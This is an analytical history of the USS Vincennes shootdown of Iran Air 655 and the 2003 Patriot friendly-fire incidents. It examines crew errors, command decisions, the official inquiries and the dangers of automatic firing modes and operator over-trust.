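The timing is a bigger problem for Rogers. Aegis dropped the A-6's track 40 seconds after the operator at FC-1 selected it. Even if he selected it at the end of 0652Z, the track was gone by about 0653:45Z, roughly when the false altitude reports began. The coordinator was also calling ranges of 11 and 10 miles, so he was clearly following the airliner. He would have had to combine the airliner's range with the altitude of an aircraft 110 miles away.

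The A-6 could still have caused an earlier error. An operator who saw 11,900 feet under the old number and then about 10,000 feet under the new one would think the aircraft had just lost nearly 2,000 feet. This could explain the descent that the operator on the military frequency remembered occurring between 25 and 20 miles. Crist wrote that GW told Rogers of a rapid descent during the final minute and 40 seconds, which began at about 0652:25Z. The A-6 could have contributed to this report if GW gave it early in that period, but probably contributed little if he gave it in the last 20 to 30 seconds, as Crowe's account implies.

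### Dotterway's statistics

Dotterway tested Rogers's account by comparing 15 points from the Aegis tapes with 18 altitudes that 12 crew members remembered. She plotted altitude against time and range and calculated correlations, which measure how closely points follow a straight line. A correlation of +1 or −1 means the points form a perfect line, and 0 means they show no linear trend.

On the tapes, the correlation between altitude and range was −0.997 without the A-6 but only −0.293 with it. These figures support two undisputed points, that the airliner climbed steadily as it approached and that the A-6 was a different aircraft.

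The remembered altitudes were more scattered and showed only a weak downward trend, with a correlation with time of −0.488. Dotterway then removed seven memories that were reasonably close to the tapes and two that seemed out of place. The remaining nine had a correlation of −0.842, which strengthened to −0.899 when she added the A-6 reading from FC-1. She concluded that eight members of the crew had probably been seeing the A-6's data and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought.

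This reasoning is circular. Dotterway removed the memories that matched a climbing airliner and then found that the rest showed a descending aircraft. Most of the remaining memories were of low altitudes in the last minute, so the line was bound to slope downward, whatever had caused the errors.

The result also depends heavily on one remembered altitude, 12,000 feet at 25 miles. Without it, the correlation among the other eight drops to about −0.46. Six of the nine altitudes come from 0654Z and are between 5,500 and 7,800 feet, far below the 11,900 feet at which the operator at FC-1 saw the A-6. Memories of the wreck falling after the missiles hit could explain these low altitudes at least as well.

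Her broader criticism of the system is stronger. She argued that the CIC lacked feedback that would have corrected mistakes. For example, Aegis reassigned track number 4474 without alerting the people still using it.

### Why nobody corrected the reports

Crist blamed GW for passing on the report of a descent without checking it on his own console, and issued him a non-punitive letter of censure. Crowe thought GW's conduct did not deserve censure, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had the letter withdrawn.

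In October 1988, three psychologists testified about the shootdown before the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association. One of them, Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan, said that people under stress may treat other people's judgments as fact (Squires, 1988, *Peril for Pilots*). GW had admitted to doing much the same when he said he had no reason to doubt the men reporting to him.

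Richard Pew, who managed experimental psychology at BBN Systems and Technologies, warned that people often give a computer's recommendation more authority than it deserves. This may help explain the F-14 label. Once an operator had attached it to the track, his colleague's judgment appeared on the large screen alongside the radar data, where it could easily be mistaken for something the system had established. The warning fits the belief that the plane was diving less well, since the computer had the altitude right and the crew relied on a shout over the net.

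Pew also said that people make more mistakes when they have to switch tasks before finishing the first one, because this puts a heavy load on memory. An operator who reads an altitude, turns to something else and comes back has to remember the old number to know whether the aircraft is climbing or descending. GW had to do this while describing two battles to his admiral by radio.

Robert Helmreich of the University of Texas thought that more training under high stress might have led the crew to stop and examine "the links in the chain", by which he meant double-checking what was happening. The crew had little time, but looking at a number on a console takes seconds. Rogers had a harder job, because he had to know which of the many reports he heard needed checking.

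### How much the two errors mattered

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and he told the House Armed Services Committee in September 1988 that the crew had misread its data (Stars and Stripes, 1988). He wrote in his findings that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied only on the information from Aegis. Rogers would have seen an aircraft climbing inside an airway and sending only a civil code, although it would still have been approaching him from a military airfield without answering his warnings.

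Crowe did not think the F-14 label was critical. Without it, the aircraft would have remained "unknown assumed enemy", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. An attacker could send a civil code or no code at all, as Iranian F-4s had done on 18 April. Carlucci agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports him saying that the crew's errors, even taken together, did not seem to change the picture decisively.

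Their argument shows that Rogers could have fired without the F-14 label, but not that he would have. Rear Admiral Less agreed to the plan to fire after hearing that the aircraft was an F-14. If the scenario fulfilment explanation is right, the label also helped to cause the false reports of a descent.

Crist and Crowe disagreed more openly about the descent. Crist thought that GW's last report, of an aircraft rapidly descending towards the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report alone had been decisive. Rogers had testified that it was only one piece of information among many, and Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. But Fogarty had called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft was not hostile.

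Rogers's behaviour gives some support to Crist. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he already believed it was an F-14 that was closing on him and ignoring his warnings, yet he decided to wait. By the time he fired, he had also heard that it was descending. But it was also about ten miles closer, and he was running out of time to fire again if he missed. Because he heard the report of a descent as the aircraft was getting closer, nobody can say with confidence whether he would have fired at an aircraft he knew to be climbing.

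## Was the shootdown caused by overload or by the captain's decisions?

Rear Admiral Fogarty and the senior officers who endorsed his report judged Captain Rogers mostly on what he did in the minutes after Flight 655 took off. Critics thought the judgment should have started half an hour earlier, when Rogers took his ship north at high speed after the Iranian gunboats. If he had no need to do that, he caused much of the confusion in the CIC himself. The critics also suspected that the official account dwelt on stress because doing so spared the people in command from blame.

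The journalist David Evans made the fullest version of this argument in 1993, in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. He interviewed Rogers and other officers, and watched a video that a Navy camera crew had shot from the ship's bridge.

### The run north

The fight began with the helicopter. American rules required its crew to stay at least four miles from the Iranian boats, but the pilot, Lieutenant Mark Collier, admitted under oath that he had gone closer. He denied it in a letter to Newsweek four years later. The shots his crew reported at 0615Z may therefore have been warning shots.

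Rogers told Evans that he headed north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter was about 19 miles away, already within the missiles' range, and could fly off at three times the ship's speed. Rogers gave the Navy Times a different reason, that he lost contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. That is a better reason for moving closer, but it is not a reason to go on and attack the boats.

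Rogers's orders are also in dispute. Admiral Crowe wrote in 1988 that the Vincennes had orders to support the frigate Montgomery. Captain Richard McKenna, who commanded the surface ships from Bahrain, later said he had told Rogers that morning to leave the helicopter there and come back.

Evans put the next half hour in this order:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 0616Z | The Vincennes starts after the boats, at least seven miles away |
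| 0639Z | Rogers asks to fire on boats that he describes as closing on his ships |
| About 0640Z | The Vincennes and the Montgomery enter Iranian waters |
| 0641Z | Rogers gets permission to fire |
| 0642Z | The boats turn towards the Vincennes |
| 0643Z | The Vincennes opens fire |
| 0647Z | Flight 655 takes off |

The timing of the boats' turn matters most. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense report, Crowe wrote that two boats turned towards the American ships, and that the Americans took this as hostile intent, got permission to fire and did so. But in July 1992 he told the House Armed Services Committee that the boats had turned at 0642Z. Rogers already had permission by then, so the turn cannot be why he asked for it. It could still be why he fired a minute later. However, a cruiser had chased the boats for 25 minutes, and they might have turned to defend themselves.

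The video supports Evans on some points. It shows the crew of one gunboat relaxing on deck as the cruiser passes, and the Iranians' return fire landing hundreds of yards short, 45 seconds after the Vincennes's first rounds. Rogers told investigators that shrapnel or spent bullets had hit his bow, but Evans saw only dents with the paint intact, which he attributed to ordinary wear. This is only Evans's interpretation of the video. Rogers also feared what the boats would do if they reached his ship, and that fear could have been justified even if none of them had yet hit it.

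### Iranian waters

The US government first said the fight took place outside Iran's territory. In a letter to Congress that War on the Rocks reprinted, President Reagan said the two ships had been "operating in international waters". Vice President George Bush told the United Nations that Iranian vessels had attacked a neutral ship and then the Vincennes.

Four years later, Newsweek and the ABC programme Nightline reported that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters. Newsweek's story, "Sea of Lies", opens by describing Rogers as a man who had never been under fire and "longed to see action"; RealClearHistory's *Iran Airliner Shootdown* (2018) includes this opening. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought* (1992), the Pentagon then acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters for at least part of the incident, and Crowe confirmed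 that it was there when it fired on the airliner. Rogers continued to deny it, telling Evans, "At no time were we in Iranian territorial waters."

The evidence on the crossing is against Rogers. Crowe told Congress that the Aegis tapes definitely showed it. On the video, the navigator announces that the ship is passing the 12-mile limit on its way back out. In December 1988, the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had already used navigation data from American naval officers to place the ship inside the limit. The public version of Fogarty's report did not mention the crossing.

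Crowe argued that the Vincennes had a right to be in Iranian waters under innocent passage, the rule that lets foreign ships pass peacefully through a country's coastal waters. Evans objected that Rogers "wasn't passing anywhere".

The 12-mile limit had little to do with overload, since Rogers's crew would have had as many reports to check a mile outside it. But the government's account of the fight was harder to trust because it left out facts that helped show who was chasing whom.

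Newsweek and Nightline also suggested that the Navy had orders to provoke Iran in order to help Iraq. Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked the Pentagon to investigate. Rogers said he knew of no such orders, and Crowe dismissed charges of a cover-up as "patently false". Evans's case against Rogers does not depend on secret orders, because a captain can start an unnecessary fight without them.

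### What Carlson saw from USS Sides

Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, was the first officer from the scene to criticise Rogers in print. In September 1989 he wrote in the Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*, that the Vincennes had a reputation for aggression. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, other sailors had nicknamed her "Robo Cruiser", and Carlson guessed that her crew "hankered for the opportunity to show their stuff".

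The nickname went back to 2 June, the second day of the Vincennes's first patrol. An Iranian frigate had stopped a merchant ship to search it, which international law allowed. Rogers took control of the Sides and ordered it to follow about 1,500 yards behind the frigate. Captain Robert Hattan, who was about to hand the Sides over to Carlson, protested that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed, released the Sides from Rogers's control and told Rogers to back off.

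In *Storm Center* (1992), Rogers dated this incident to 14 June and presented himself as cautious, but he later admitted to Evans that the date was wrong. Carlson had quarrelled with Rogers in public, but Hattan confirmed Carlson's account. Still, the incident shows how Rogers handled a different ship a month earlier, and the investigators never mentioned it.

On 3 July the Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and received its tracks over the data link. Carlson's tactical action officer told him the Vincennes had labelled the new contact an F-14. Carlson looked at its height and speed, asked whether it was using its radar, and had his crew point a fire-control radar at it. In his experience, Iranian military aircraft turned for home when a fire-control radar was pointed at them, but this one flew on.

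He then declared the aircraft no threat. It was slow and climbing, gave off no radar signals, and was well within range of his missiles. He also knew of no case of an F-14 attacking a ship. When he heard that Rogers meant to shoot at 20 miles, he was astonished and went through his reasons again. But he did not call Rogers, because he thought, "He must know something I don't know."

### Is the comparison fair?

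Comparing Rogers with Carlson is fair in one important respect, because Carlson also believed the aircraft was an F-14. Crowe thought it would have been a threat to Rogers with or without that label, but Carlson saw no reason to fire even with it.

But Carlson had an easier judgement to make. *Vincennes probably sought encounter, officer contends* (Stars and Stripes, 1989) quotes him as saying that he based his judgement partly on how close the aircraft would come to the Sides, and that he knew its course would take it directly over the Vincennes. An aircraft that will pass well clear of one ship can be a serious danger to another. Carlson had sent his crew to battle stations, but he was not in a gun battle, and nobody was telling him that the aircraft was diving.

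Fogarty's investigators recorded in 1988 that Carlson thought the aircraft was no threat to his ship, so he did not form that judgement in hindsight. He explained his reasons in detail only in 1989 and afterwards, however, and hindsight may have sharpened them.

The comparison also shows a failure on the Sides. The ship's specialists recognised the airliner's civil code, but Carlson learned of this only after the missiles had hit. Evans writes that they recognised it at almost the same moment as the launch, although two of the sailors remembered doing so earlier. Carlson accepted some of the blame, writing that he should have pushed for another check of the IFF. He also told investigators that there had been enough information to prevent the shootdown if people had processed it properly.

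If the two sailors remembered correctly, a vital report failed to reach the captain of a ship that was not fighting anyone, so overload from the gun battle cannot explain the failure.

### The civil aviation inquiry and the court case

ICAO's governing council ordered an investigation on 14 July 1988. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Assails World Body's Ruling on Airbus Downing*, the investigators found that the airliner had flown like a commercial aircraft and that only the last American challenge, from the USS Sides, was specific enough for the pilot to know it was for him. The challenges also gave the aircraft's ground speed, which was about 50 knots higher than the airspeed on the pilot's instruments. The Vincennes could not listen to his conversations with air traffic controllers.

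Rogers took the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, but poor warnings and missing radios probably caused the silence. Neither Rogers's decision to fight the gunboats nor his workload explains why the radios were missing.

ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992) records that Iran asked the council to condemn the shootdown, recognize it as an international crime and call for the United States to pay compensation. In March 1989 the council instead deplored an "accidental destruction" that resulted from errors in identification. The American representative called the decision balanced, while Iran's representative warned that it would encourage more such violence.

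Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989, according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), its main written argument. Iran did not accept that the crew had made a mistake, because Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. It also cited Carlson's remark that the crew was eager to show what it could do. Iran argued that even a mistake would have been reckless, and that the Vincennes would have had no right to shoot down a real F-14 flying in Iranian airspace without attacking.

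The judges never ruled on any of this. In February 1996 the United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle the case and some older Iranian claims. The families of Iranian victims received $61.8 million of that, at $300,000 for each wage earner killed and $150,000 for each other victim. The United States did not admit liability, so the payment is not evidence that Rogers acted recklessly.

### Who was disciplined?

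The Navy disciplined nobody. The only penalty anyone proposed was General Crist's letter of censure to GW, whom the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names as Lieutenant Commander Lustig. Crowe thought Lustig did not deserve the letter. He also objected that such a letter is supposed to be private and to help an officer improve, which was hardly possible once the press was following the case.

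The official report attributed the shootdown largely to forces outside the Americans' control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. Rogers kept his command and received the Legion of Merit in 1990 for his service as captain. Everyone aboard the Vincennes and the Montgomery received a combat ribbon.

Carlson's explanation to Evans was that blaming him for staying silent would have forced the investigators to blame Rogers for firing, and then to ask why Rogers was fighting the boats at all. That question would have led to Rear Admiral Less, whose headquarters had given Rogers permission. Evans added that the truth would have embarrassed Bush, who was running for president that year. Both explanations are guesses about motive, but the omission they try to explain is real. In his endorsement, Crowe wrote only that the two ships "closed the general areas of the small boats"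 and did not address whether they should have.

In 1992 a congressman asked Crowe whether he found any fault with Rogers. Crowe replied that he had found no "malperformance of a criminal nature". Evans pointed out that military law also lets the Navy hold a captain responsible for mistakes that are not crimes.

### What each account leaves out

Rogers defended himself by citing his duty to his ship and crew, and what his team had told him. In *Storm Center* he wrote that he asked about the aircraft's IFF code again just before authorising the launch, and that his crew confirmed it was military. If so, he did try to check, but he had to ask the same people who had made the original mistake. Crist approved of Rogers's decision to fire. He also noted that the way Rogers rearranged his team for the Gulf had removed a "double check", but he did not think Rogers could have foreseen this.

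Crowe's broader defence listed the problems that Rogers "could not control or discount", starting with the gun battle. On Evans's evidence, Rogers had more control over the battle than over anything else on the list. Without it, he would also have had less reason to suspect that the aircraft was part of a combined attack. But the aircraft would still have come from a military airfield and left the warnings unanswered, which were also on Crowe's list.

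The run north probably left Rogers less time to decide, as well as distracting him. Evans says Rogers steamed at top speed for 30 minutes, which at 30 knots is 15 miles. The airliner took a little over two minutes to fly that far. If the whole run had been towards Bandar Abbas, staying put could have given him nearly six minutes instead of three minutes and 40 seconds.

The critics have more trouble explaining the crew's mistakes. The captain's aggressiveness does not explain why a radio reply from the airfield appeared on an operator's panel, or why a crewman reported that a climbing aircraft was diving. The battle may have encouraged the crewman's false reports, but he had few aircraft to follow, and his console showed the correct altitude.

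Rogers held his fire for more than a minute after GW asked to shoot, which suggests he wasn't looking for an excuse to shoot down an aircraft. He was much more clearly aggressive in pursuing the gunboats.

Overload is still a good explanation of why Rogers and GW did not check what they heard, because both were following two battles at once. But much of that load came from a fight that Rogers had chosen to pursue and his superiors had let him begin.

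## Why were Patriot batteries set to fire automatically?

Captain Rogers had to turn a key before the Vincennes could fire, whereas a Patriot battery in automatic mode could fire without anyone touching a control. According to Hawley, when the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the US Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode. By 2003, automatic mode was the normal way to fight ballistic missiles.

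### Firing logic from a nuclear defence system

A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company's engineers had adapted the automatic firing logic from Safeguard, the first American defence against nuclear ballistic missiles to go into service. The United States ran Safeguard only briefly, in the 1970s. Once someone gave permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle automatically.

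That was reasonable for what Hawley called "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon". Safeguard's battle would have taken place at the edge of space, where there are no airliners or friendly fighters to hit by mistake, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error to stop one more warhead. Patriot operates much lower, in crowded airspace where radar tracks are easier to misjudge.

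Hawley considered Patriot's semi-automatic mode only slightly more automated than Hawk, the missile system that came before Patriot. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how air defence had been moving towards automation for some time. Patriot's weapon included logic similar to that of Missile Minder, an earlier command system that could recommend which unit should shoot at which threat and, if its operators let it, generate the orders by itself.

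Hawley and colleagues also reproduce a scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from level one, where a person does everything, to level ten, where the computer acts and ignores the person. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it in time. Patriot's two modes fit these two levels fairly well, so they are one step apart on the scale. But Hawley saw a sharp break between them, because only the automatic mode took the operator out of direct control.

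### The argument from saturation

The best argument for automatic firing is the danger of a saturation attack, in which an enemy launches so many missiles at once that people cannot authorise shots quickly enough.

In an illustration with invented numbers, twelve missiles come into a battery's view five seconds apart. The operator needs eight seconds to examine each one and authorise a shot, and he takes them in the order they appear. He has to authorise each shot within 30 seconds of the missile's appearance, or the interceptor will arrive too late.

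| Missile | Appears at (seconds) | Operator authorises at (seconds) | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 32 | 17 |
| 8 | 35 | 64 | 29 |
| 9 | 40 | 72 | 32, too late |
| 12 | 55 | 96 | 41, too late |

He needs eight seconds for each missile, but a new one appears every five, so the delay grows by three seconds with every missile. The ninth is the first he fails to stop, and if he carries on in order, he also misses the last three. If he gave up on the ninth at once, he could authorise the tenth and eleventh in time and miss only two missiles instead of four. But to see this, he would have to calculate his backlog during the attack.

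The interval between missiles matters more here than their number. If missiles came ten seconds apart, the same operator could keep up indefinitely. A second person would not necessarily double his speed, because two members of a Patriot crew work on the same decision. According to MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the control officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage, and his assistant fires the missile.

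The 30-second limit in the example has a real counterpart, which the U.S. Army calls the "time to last launch". To calculate it, Patriot's computer takes the time a target needs to reach the place it threatens and subtracts the time an interceptor needs to get there. When the result falls below zero, the target may get through before an interceptor can meet it.

Hawley also argues that intercepting even a single ballistic missile is too complex and leaves too little time for a person to take part directly. The semi-automatic mode did not give operators enough help to do so.

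Both arguments are much weaker for aircraft, which fly more slowly than ballistic missiles and may well be friendly. There was also little sign in the 2003 war of the mass attack that automatic mode was good for. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counted only 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the main fighting, nine of them against ballistic missiles. Commanders could not have known beforehand that there would be so few, and the argument about single missiles would have applied even without a mass attack.

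### How the computer picked its targets

Patriot crews had to choose separate settings for firing and identification. The U.S. Army preferred automatic identification because it considered the computer faster, more reliable and more consistent than people. So even a crew that fired every missile by hand would normally have let the computer label aircraft as friendly or hostile.

The computer based each track's label on a score. Every few seconds it compared the track's position, speed, IFF replies and any jamming with criteria that the crew had entered. It added points for signs of a friend, such as flying in a safe corridor, and subtracted points for signs of an enemy, such as entering a prohibited area. A valid Mode IV reply made the track a "true friend" whatever its score. The crew could not change the points for individual signs, but they could choose between three sets of values, for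 peacetime, increased alert and war.

An order called the weapons control status determined what the computer could then fire at. Under "weapons hold", it did not fire automatically, though an operator could still engage a hostile track manually. Under "weapons tight", it fired automatically at tracks labelled hostile, and under "weapons free" it also fired at unknown ones. It never fired automatically at a track labelled friendly.

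Next, the computer ranked the eligible targets in a queue, mainly by the importance of the place each one threatened and the time left to stop it. It revised the queue every second. In automatic mode, it engaged targets in that order, but could move on to the next if it could not yet engage the first. In semi-automatic mode, an operator selected each target and pressed a button to engage it.

The queue on a battery's screen kept its old order until someone pressed a button to refresh it, though a blinking track number warned that the order had changed. In automatic mode, the computer could therefore fire in an order that the operator's screen did not yet show.

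### Was it really all or nothing?

According to the 1987 manual, an operator could change a track's label, switch the whole area to weapons hold or engage a target he chose while the system was in automatic mode. That is more control than one might expect from Hawley's complaint that the mode was all-or-nothing.

But these controls were of limited use in the last seconds before a launch. Weapons hold stopped automatic fire at every target in the area, including real attackers. Changing a label protected one aircraft, but only if the operator already suspected the computer was wrong. The crew had most of their influence earlier, when they entered the corridors, prohibited areas and places to defend into the computer.

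Weapons tight was the closest thing to a middle setting, because the computer would fire at tracks it labeled hostile and leave unknown ones to the crew. This protected a friendly aircraft that the computer labeled unknown, but not one it mislabeled as hostile.

### Why the first guidance was against it

From the late 1970s until 1984, Hawley took part in a series of studies for Patriot's development. Some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the studies supported the opposite view, at least for use against aircraft, because Patriot's firing rules were "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases.

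The scoring system helps show why. Suppose a friendly pilot is flying home in a damaged aircraft. His transponder has failed, and he has left the safe corridor to take the shortest route. He earns no points for a coded reply or for being in the corridor, and he may lose some for crossing a prohibited area. A person might guess that the damage explains all of this, but the computer only adds up the points.

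The Army expected crews to catch some of these errors. For example, it warned them that they might have to overrule the computer when a track the computer had labelled hostile or unknown gave a Mode III reply. Crews can do this only if they know the system well and have time to think.

According to Hawley, the U.S. Army included the automatic mode because it was available from Safeguard and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. The guidance against using it does not seem to have been a permanent ban. In its 1987 manual, the Army told operators to choose the mode according to their unit's standing procedures, so practice could change without any change to the machine.

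### From aircraft to missiles

The change to automatic firing came with the new task of stopping ballistic missiles. The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft, but upgrades from 1988 gave it a limited ability to stop short-range ballistic missiles. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, the Army also introduced a new interceptor that, by its own description, had a more powerful explosive and larger fragments to destroy a missile's warhead.

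In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode and fired at Iraqi Scuds. Hawley heard of several close calls in which the system misclassified or misidentified friendly aircraft while in that mode. He describes these reports as anecdotal, and no Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in that war. The reports were still a warning, because they involved the kind of mistake that the early studies had led people to expect.

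The number of Scuds the Patriots stopped is still disputed. Hawley and colleagues wrote in 2005 that Patriot had engaged missiles successfully in both Gulf wars, but in 2007 Hawley referred to its "seeming success" in the 1991 war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told a House committee in April 1992 that film of the engagements suggested a high miss rate. If he was right, the Army trusted the automatic mode partly because it wrongly believed Patriot had succeeded in 1991.

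Patriot's worst failure of the 1991 Gulf War came on 25 February, when a battery did not fire at a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the battery's computer had been running for more than 100 hours. In that time, a tiny rounding error in its timekeeping had grown to about a third of a second, enough to make the radar search for the Scud in the wrong place.

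Automatic firing did not cause the deaths at Dhahran, and having a person approve each shot would probably not have prevented them, because the computer displayed no target for the crew to approve. But the incident showed that the software could be badly wrong without the crew noticing.

### Trusting the system without question

The Army came home from the Gulf "very full of itself", in Hawley's words, and its pride in Patriot led to complacency. He reports that it then reduced its crews' experience and the amount of training they received. Hawley had written in 2007 that it also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts at the battery and battalion consoles.

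This made some sense if, as Patriot's developers believed, automation would remove many human errors and reduce the need for training. Hawley thinks automation increases the need for training, because an operator who steps in only when something goes wrong must understand the system well enough to recognise the problem.

Crews trained for air battles much as they practised setting up the equipment, by repeating fixed routines. Those who did the routines well believed they were ready for combat. Crews also learned a rule that Hawley quotes as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the crews of 2003 did what they had learned in training and from their commanders.

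Nearly all of this evidence comes from Hawley and his colleagues, who wrote after the 2003 shootdowns, when it was easier to see which habits had been dangerous. Hawley also had an interest in showing that his own warning had been right. But he drew on the Army's classified inquiries as well as his own observations, and he criticized his own profession too.

Official doctrine in the 1990s was more cautious than this culture. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) told units to expect tight central control of their fire whenever friendly air forces controlled the sky, to prevent fratricide. But it also described "management by exception", which applied the principle of the automatic mode at a higher level of command by having commanders step in only to prevent a forbidden shot.

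The same manual calls ballistic missiles "perhaps the most alarming air threat" in many regions, and warns that they could carry chemical or nuclear warheads. Letting one such missile through could seem worse than firing at the wrong target. This brought Patriot's task closer to Safeguard's, although Patriot still had to operate among friendly aircraft.

### Hawley's 1992 warning

In 1992, Hawley was working on another automation project at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence. He read the research on how people work with automated systems and concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. He warned the people who developed the system and its training but, as he put it, "got nowhere".

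He then set out his argument in an unpublished working paper. Hawley and colleagues published a later version in 2005, arguing that people who supervise an automated system find it harder to keep track of what is going on and lose skills they no longer use. They concluded that the Army should design its equipment for supervisory work, and select and train its operators to do that work.

The published version also discusses the 2003 war, so it is not a reliable guide to exactly what Hawley predicted in 1992. But a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigation of the shootdowns read the old paper and told Hawley that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". Hawley makes a smaller claim, that research of this kind is good at predicting what sort of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when or how often they will make them.

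### What the tests had shown

According to Hawley, a series of the Army's own operational tests also showed that Patriot's automated firing logic could misclassify tracks. The developers did not fully correct this in later software, and they looked mainly for technical fixes, such as more artificial intelligence. Crew training and operating procedures did not reflect the test results, and users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

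The developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, but the Army never tested whether they could. The assumption was odd because operators were learning to trust the system without question, and an operator who doesn't know that the computer misclassifies tracks has little reason to check its classifications.

Hawley also blamed his own field. Since the mid-1980s, the Army had run a programme called MANPRINT to make sure that soldiers could use its new equipment. For Patriot, its specialists concentrated on things like controls and display symbols, and relied heavily on questionnaires. When tests revealed problems with how crews performed, people often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. Hawley reviewed about 20 years of MANPRINT documents on Patriot and found no mention of the Vincennes, although specialists had discussed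 that case widely.

The tests may also have been too easy. Even after the war, a Pentagon test report, *PATRIOT/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program (PATRIOT/MEADS CAP)*, recommended buying more simulators that could show a battalion realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

### Which functions were automatic in 2003?

A Patriot battery could carry out every step against a ballistic missile, from detecting it to guiding the interceptor, without a human decision. Hawley and colleagues call this a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode".

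The computer also detected, tracked and classified aircraft, and normally identified them. It is less clear whether a person or the computer would have decided to fire on them. Hawley writes that batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode" in April 2003, which suggests that crews could automate fire against missiles but not against aircraft. Engaging aircraft was not part of the crews' assigned task, so an allied aircraft should have been safe whether or not fire against aircraft was automated, provided the computer recognised it as an aircraft.

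An aircraft became a target for automatic fire if the computer misclassified it as a ballistic missile, and tests had found Patriot's classification unreliable.

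## How did Patriot batteries shoot down two allied aircraft in 2003?

The Patriot crew that shot down the RAF Tornado chose to fire. Ten days later, two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White after an officer gave an order that, according to Hawley, was not meant as an order to fire. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. US Central Command investigated all three incidents, and an RAF Board of Inquiry also investigated the loss of the Tornado.

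### The Tornado's descent

The Tornado, ZG710, was the second of a pair returning from Iraq as part of a larger group of coalition aircraft. It had just begun its descent to Ali Al Salem and was at 17,938 feet when the missile hit at 2:48 a.m. Kuwait time on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence reported that neither man had tried to eject and that both died instantly.

The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. According to the timeline in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the battery detected the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace. The computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile only when it began to descend. The crew then saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft by IFF, got no reply and fired.

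If McCarthy has the order of events right, the crew could have found one reason for doubt in the track's history. A missile launched from an aircraft would more likely have appeared as a new track than as an existing track that suddenly changed its symbol.

The computer's criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. Broad criteria make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile but more likely to mistake an aircraft for one. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The system did not rule out a missile even though, as the Australian Army website The Cove points out, it had data on the Tornado's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and the aircraft was flying as one of a pair.

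Some press accounts describe the mistake differently. In *Blue On Blue*, a report for the Texas television station CBS 11, Riggs (2004) cites Army sources who said the radar showed the Tornado as a cruise missile, but also writes that it appeared as a ballistic missile. The British board is a better source on this point because it had witness statements from both countries and shared information with the US Army's investigators.

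### Why the Tornado gave no friendly reply

The board concluded that a Mode IV reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. It also found that the battery's Mode IV equipment was working throughout.

The fault was in the Tornado. Ground crew had tested its Mode IV before the engines started, and it passed. An RAF Rapier anti-aircraft missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft also reported no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission, so it may have been flying without IFF for hours.

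The navigator had checked the switches at the right times, and the board rejected the idea that he had turned the system off, by accident or on purpose. The most likely cause was a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists a study of the Tornado's IFF by the defence company QinetiQ among the reasons the Ministry of Defence took so long to publish its findings.

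Mode I could have been a backup if the battery had loaded the codes. The board thought the battery's poor communications might have made the codes harder to obtain. It counted the missing codes as a contributory factor because they made the accident more likely. However, they may have made no difference that night if the power failure had also disabled the Tornado's Mode I.

### Fifty tracks and one minute

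The battery was monitoring up to 50 tracks at the time, according to FlightGlobal, and had shot down an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before. Its crew fired at the Tornado from 25 kilometres away.

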